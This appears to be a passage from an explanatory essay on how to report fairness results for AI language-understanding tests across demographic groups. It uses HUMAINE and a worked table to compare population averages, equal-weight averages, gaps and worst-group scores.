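Missing prompts are harder to notice than missing people. A participant who has 15 minutes and can choose any topic may ask about football and leave out the benefits appeal they are worried about. In HUMAINE, 71.5% of conversations were requests for information and 10.5% sought personal advice. Giving older participants more weight also gives more weight to the questions they asked in the study, which may differ from those they ask at home.

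Quality checks can remove prompts too. During HUMAINE's conversations, GPT-4o mini checked for low effort, such as one-word replies and repeated messages, and warned participants when it found any. The study excluded people after three warnings. Fewer than 1.6% of participants were excluded, and most of them were probably careless. But someone who writes very short messages, or repeats a question because the chatbot misread it, could also look careless. The warnings may also have led other participants to write more fully than they normally would, which would make their messages easier to understand.

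### An average, every group's score or the worst group's score

Once a team has a reliable result for each group, it has to decide what to publish. Adding a third system, Z, to the earlier example shows how much that choice matters. The population is again 60% A and 40% B.

| System | Group A | Group B | Population average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 60% | 78.0% | 60% | 30 points |
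| Y | 84% | 80% | 82.4% | 80% | 4 points |
| Z | 78% | 78% | 78.0% | 78% | 0 points |

The population average is the best guide to how many people a system will fail. But it can't distinguish X from Z, even though X fails group B nearly twice as often. A small group also has little effect on the average. If B were 2% of the population, a system that understood none of B's requests would lose at most two points.

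Some researchers instead give every group equal weight in the average. *APPA* (2026) reports this average along with the lowest group score. Equal weights stop a large group from dominating, but they make the result depend on how the researchers divided people into groups. Splitting one group into three would triple its weight relative to each other group, without any change in the people or the system.

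The gap between groups is a poor target on its own. Y is better than Z for both groups, even though Z has no gap. A developer could close X's gap by making X misread more of group A's requests.

The worst group's score avoids that problem, since making the system worse for A can't raise it, but chance can make it misleadingly low. If a system understands exactly 80% of requests from each of 22 groups, and a test has 100 requests per group, the lowest measured score will be about 72% on average. It would be wrong to report that group as badly served, and a different group would probably score lowest if the test were repeated. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) compares the worst of 24 groups with the average group and finds the worst group behind for every model tested. It presents this as a reason to improve the worst group's results, but the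 worst group is always behind the average unless every group has exactly the same score. To find out whether the shortfall is real, a team could use half of the data to pick the worst group and the other half to measure its score.

HUMAINE's leaderboard shows each model's best and worst group and a consistency score, which is 100 for the model whose results vary least across the 22 groups. A model could therefore score 100 even if every group rated it equally low. Prolific cautions that the difference between a model's best and worst groups may be small, so readers need the groups' scores as well as their names.

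Publishing every group's score lets readers calculate any of these summaries. A hospital could weight the scores by the age mix of its own patients, and a charity could look only at the people it helps. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of fairness in speech recognition and related systems, says that reporting results separately for each group is the most common practice in that field, and that explicit measures such as the largest gap make studies easier to compare. But a reader given 22 scores for each of 54 models will probably look for a single number anyway, or pick the group that suits their argument.

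Results from a test of understanding should start with the full table of scores, including the margin of error for each score and the number of people and prompts behind it. A population average can go beside the table if the test's makers name the population and publish the weights. The worst group's score matters most where a misreading could hurt someone, as in medical advice, because a good average does not help the people a system regularly misunderstands. In those cases it would be reasonable to set a minimum score for every group and compare averages only among the systems that meet it.
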